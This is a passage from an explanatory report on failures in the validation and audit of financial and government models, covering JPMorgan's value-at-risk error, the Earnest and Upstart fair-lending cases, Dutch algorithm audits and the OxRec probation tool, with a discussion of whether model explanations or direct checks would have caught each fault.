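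The office measured its risk as value at risk, the loss a portfolio should exceed on only about one day in twenty. In January 2012 this figure exceeded the office's limit. At the end of that month the bank approved a new model, which cut the reported figure by about half and ended the breach.

According to the task force, the analyst who built the model had never built one of this kind before. It ran on spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to another by hand. The validators noticed that this invited errors but approved the model anyway, relying on a plan to automate it that the office did not complete. They also did little back-testing and felt some pressure to finish quickly.

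One spreadsheet divided each price change by the sum of the old and new prices instead of their average. If a price rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet would give 10/210, or 4.8 percent, instead of 10/105, or 9.5 percent. The task force thought this error probably halved the measured volatility, though it could not say how much of the fall in value at risk came from it. In May the bank went back to the old model.

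The validators were short of time, but they had the skill to see the danger in the inexperienced developer's model. They either lacked the authority to enforce their condition or didn't follow up on it, since the model stayed in use although nobody had met the condition. The people who built the model also worked in the office that needed it to produce a lower number.

A correct figure might not have prevented the loss. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of 2012, and managers let trading continue despite most of them.

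### Earnest's missing tests

Earnest, an American student lender, agreed in 2025 to pay $2.5 million to settle claims about its lending models. The terms are in the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement that avoids a lawsuit. Earnest denies the allegations and admits no violation.

The Attorney General alleges that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact, meaning unequal effects on protected groups. Until September 2017, its model for refinancing student loans used the average default rate at the applicant's college. According to the Attorney General, this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. The model was a scorecard with inputs and weights chosen by hand, so a reviewer could have seen that it used the default rate.

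Until June 2023, a separate fixed rule rejected every applicant without at least a green card, before Earnest assessed whether they could repay. Like other automatic cut-offs, this rule would probably fall outside the 2026 American definition of a model. The settlement requires Earnest to test both its automatic rejection rules and its models every year.

Human decisions were no better documented. Until 2018, underwriters could override the model on approval and price, but the company had no written policy on exceptions and did not routinely record them. Underwriters had a five-page list of factors to consider but no instructions on how to weigh them. One of the company's later models was designed, at least in part, to replicate decisions made this way. Comparing that model with past decisions could therefore have made it look accurate simply because it copied them.

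Earnest's policy included one relevant control, which required the compliance officer to receive a written certificate that each new lending criterion met the fair-lending rules. According to the Attorney General, the officer never received one. An auditor could have found this by asking for the certificates.

The Attorney General's account mentions no model validator or internal auditor. The alleged failures are therefore mostly missing checks rather than poor ones, and are hard to attribute to a lack of skill or independence. The compliance officer evidently had too little standing to obtain the certificates, or did not ask for them. The settlement requires Earnest to set up an oversight team whose chairperson is responsible for the tests, to maintain an inventory of models, and to keep records for four years.

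### Upstart and the less discriminatory model

Upstart, an American lending platform, let outsiders examine its model. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a consumer group, claimed that Upstart charged graduates of mostly Black or Hispanic colleges more than similar borrowers. Upstart disputed this, but ten months later it agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor, working with two firms of analysts. Relman Colfax published its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model*, in 2024.

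The monitor found no evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race or sex. It could not rule out proxies altogether, because machine-learning models combine inputs internally and the test did not cover those combinations. It also found that the model approved Black applicants less often, by a margin large enough to require a search for alternatives.

The search produced a model that would probably have reduced the gap. But even with three years of access, the monitor did not finish its analysis before Upstart updated its own model, so it recommended a procedure for future updates instead of a replacement model.

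The monitor and Upstart then disagreed about how much accuracy loss was acceptable in a fairer model. The monitor estimated a range of likely performance for the current model and would accept any alternative that scored within it. Upstart compared the two models directly and estimated the uncertainty in the difference in their performance.

An invented example shows how both could be right. The current model scores 0.800 on some measure of accuracy, with a standard error of 0.005, so its range runs from about 0.790 to 0.810. A fairer model scores 0.793, which is inside the range. But the analysts test both models on the same applicants, and a batch of unusual borrowers lowers both scores together. If the errors in the two scores have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of the difference is

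√(2 × 0.005² × (1 − 0.95)) ≈ 0.0016

The gap of 0.007 is then more than four standard errors, so the fairer model is almost certainly a little less accurate, though the loss may be too small to notice in practice.

Upstart's method seems better for testing whether a difference exists. The monitor asked the more important question, whether the difference has any practical effect, but a range of this kind is an awkward way to answer it. If the range reflects sampling error, four times as many test applicants would narrow it to between 0.795 and 0.805, and the fairer model would then fail even though neither model had changed.

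Relman Colfax describes a more practical standard that some lenders use. If a lender rebuilds a model only when its performance drops by more than 5 percent on later data, it can also accept a fairer alternative that performs up to 5 percent worse. A validator could write that limit down before the search for alternatives begins, when nobody knows which model the limit will favour.

The monitor had expertise, independence and access to the data, but it could not require Upstart to adopt its standard, and it conceded that a court might side with the company. Its challenge still had considerable effect, because Upstart accepted nearly all the other recommendations, including a stricter threshold for starting a search.

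Upstart Network's independent monitor found pricing disparities for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, but all were below its threshold for practical significance. The Student Borrower Protection Center's public summary, *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024), states that the monitor found none. An auditor who reads only the summary of a validation report can miss the same kind of detail.

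### Nine Dutch algorithms and a probation tool

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), the Dutch government's external auditor, examined nine government algorithms in 2022, including systems that award rent allowance, address traffic fines, check passport photographs and forecast crime. It published the full report in Dutch as *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022) and a summary in English as *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022).

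The court scored each algorithm against questions on governance, data and model, privacy, and IT controls. While developing the questions, the court held sessions to agree on definitions because lawyers, IT specialists and data scientists meant different things by "bias" and even "algorithm", according to *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*.

Three of the nine algorithms met the requirements. All three were technically simple, such as the one that matches number plates to addresses. Both complex algorithms failed, as did four simple ones. At three organisations, the main weakness was in IT controls. Six of the nine organisations could not tell whether only the right employees had access to the algorithm and its data.

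Some organisations also did not compare the number of cases that entered the algorithm with the number that came out, a basic check that nobody has been dropped by mistake. They took the absence of error messages as proof that everything had worked.

The court's auditors got to see most of the models and could explain in outline how they worked. The exception was the passport photo system. The agency that used it had outsourced it without clear contract terms and did not know which features of a photo the software used. The court warned that the software might reject people of some nationalities more often. The agency could have tested for that without seeing inside the software, by submitting photos of people from different groups and counting the rejections.

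Most of the organisations did not check for bias and did not routinely have the expertise to do so. The court reported the missing checks and said it could not rule out bias. Establishing whether bias existed would have required measuring outcomes for different groups, which is closer to a validator's work.

Several organisations rejected some of the findings, and the Netherlands Court of Audit called the responses of the police and the migration department worrying. The responsible minister asked the organisations' own information and privacy officers whether they could keep using the six algorithms in the meantime, and was satisfied with their assurances. The court's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) later found that government organisations classify most of their AI systems as minimal risk. As at the British banks, the people who use a system help decide how closely others check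 it.

In February 2026, Dutch justice inspectors reported errors in the algorithms the probation service uses to estimate whether people will reoffend, according to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026). The service uses them in about 44,000 cases a year. One of these algorithms, OxRec, had the formulas for convicted people and suspects swapped since 2018. It also relied on old data about Swedish prisoners, gave too little weight to drug use and left out serious psychological problems. In most cases it underestimated the risk.

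Researchers had warned the ministry in 2020 that OxRec's use of postcodes could lead to ethnic profiling. That was a reasonable concern about the design, but a design review would not necessarily reveal that the service had installed the formulas the wrong way round. The service has now stopped using the systems.

### Whether explanations would have exposed the faults

For each case, the table compares what an accurate explanation would have shown with a more direct check. The last two columns are inferences, since nobody ran these comparisons at the time.

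| Fault | What an accurate explanation would have shown | More direct check |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan's formula divided by the wrong number | The same main risks as before, with smaller amounts | Recalculate one line by hand; back-test |
| Earnest's scorecard used college default rates | An input that everyone could already see | Compare approval rates between groups |
| Earnest's refusal letters gave wrong reasons | The right reasons | Compare the list of available reasons with the model's inputs |
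| Upstart's model approved fewer Black applicants | Perhaps which inputs contributed to the gap | Compare approval rates, then test alternative models |
| The passport agency could not check its software | Possibly which parts of a photo led to a rejection | Contract rights; rejection rates by group |
| OxRec's formulas were in the wrong place | The wrong formula, described correctly | Run a case with a known answer |

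Back-testing would have been especially effective at JPMorgan. If daily results follow a bell curve and the reported value at risk is half what it should be, losses exceed it on about one day in five instead of one in twenty. Over 60 trading days, validators would see about twelve such losses instead of the expected three. They could have run this test on past prices before approving the model.

Reliable explanations of the model's decisions would have been most useful for Earnest's refusal letters. Employees chose reasons from a fixed menu, which at various times lacked some of the educational inputs that the models used. If the true reason was missing, they picked another. A later system generated reasons automatically but sometimes failed to give a specific one, and an employee then had to infer the model's reason without being able to see it. The settlement calls for interpretable models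 and a way to validate each reason in every letter.

An explanation could also have raised doubts about OxRec. A probation officer who saw a list of its inputs might have asked why none covered serious psychological problems. The explanation would have been much less useful for finding the swapped formulas, unless the reader already knew what the weights should be.

In most of these cases, a simple recalculation, a comparison of outcomes or access to documents would have helped more than an explanation, partly because few of the models were opaque. Of the credit models, only Upstart's clearly used modern machine learning, and even there the monitor found the problem by comparing approvals.

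### Why the cases give no failure rate

Published cases are a poor sample of validators' work, because faults caught before launch seldom become public. The number of public failures depends on several things at once:

public failures = models × share with a serious fault × share of those faults that validators miss × share of missed faults that become public

The number of publicly known failures does not show how well validators catch faults, because it also depends on how many models are faulty. If 5 percent of 1,000 models have a serious fault, validators miss a tenth of the faults, and 40 percent of the missed faults become public, the public sees two failures. The public would also see two if validators were much less effective and missed half the faults, but only 1 percent of the models had one.

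The same selection affects the comparison between explanations and other checks. If SHAP charts help validators catch leaked inputs before launch, those faults never become cases. Public cases disproportionately involve faults that a bank's usual tools fail to catch, so the cases probably understate how useful explanations are, and may also understate the value of back-tests.

Enforcement cases also give a selective picture of failures. Agencies pursue cases that they can prove and that fall under their laws, so the cases tend to involve missing documents or unequal approval rates rather than subtle errors in a model. Settlements end disputes before a court has tested the facts. Upstart is unusual because it agreed to the monitoring, which a company with more to hide might have refused.

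Reviews that start without a known failure are less selective. But the Netherlands Court of Audit chose algorithms with large effects and a high risk of misuse, and it warns against generalizing from its results to the government as a whole. The three passes out of nine therefore cannot be used as a pass rate for Dutch algorithms. MAS also selected its banks, and the PRA published no counts.

A supervisor could estimate a failure rate much more accurately by having its own specialists revalidate models drawn at random from banks' inventories. It could also ask banks to report the faults that validators found before launch, with the type of fault and the check that revealed it, and publish the totals without naming the banks. Banks would have to trust that the supervisor would not penalize them for an honest count, since the bank with the best validators might report the most faults.
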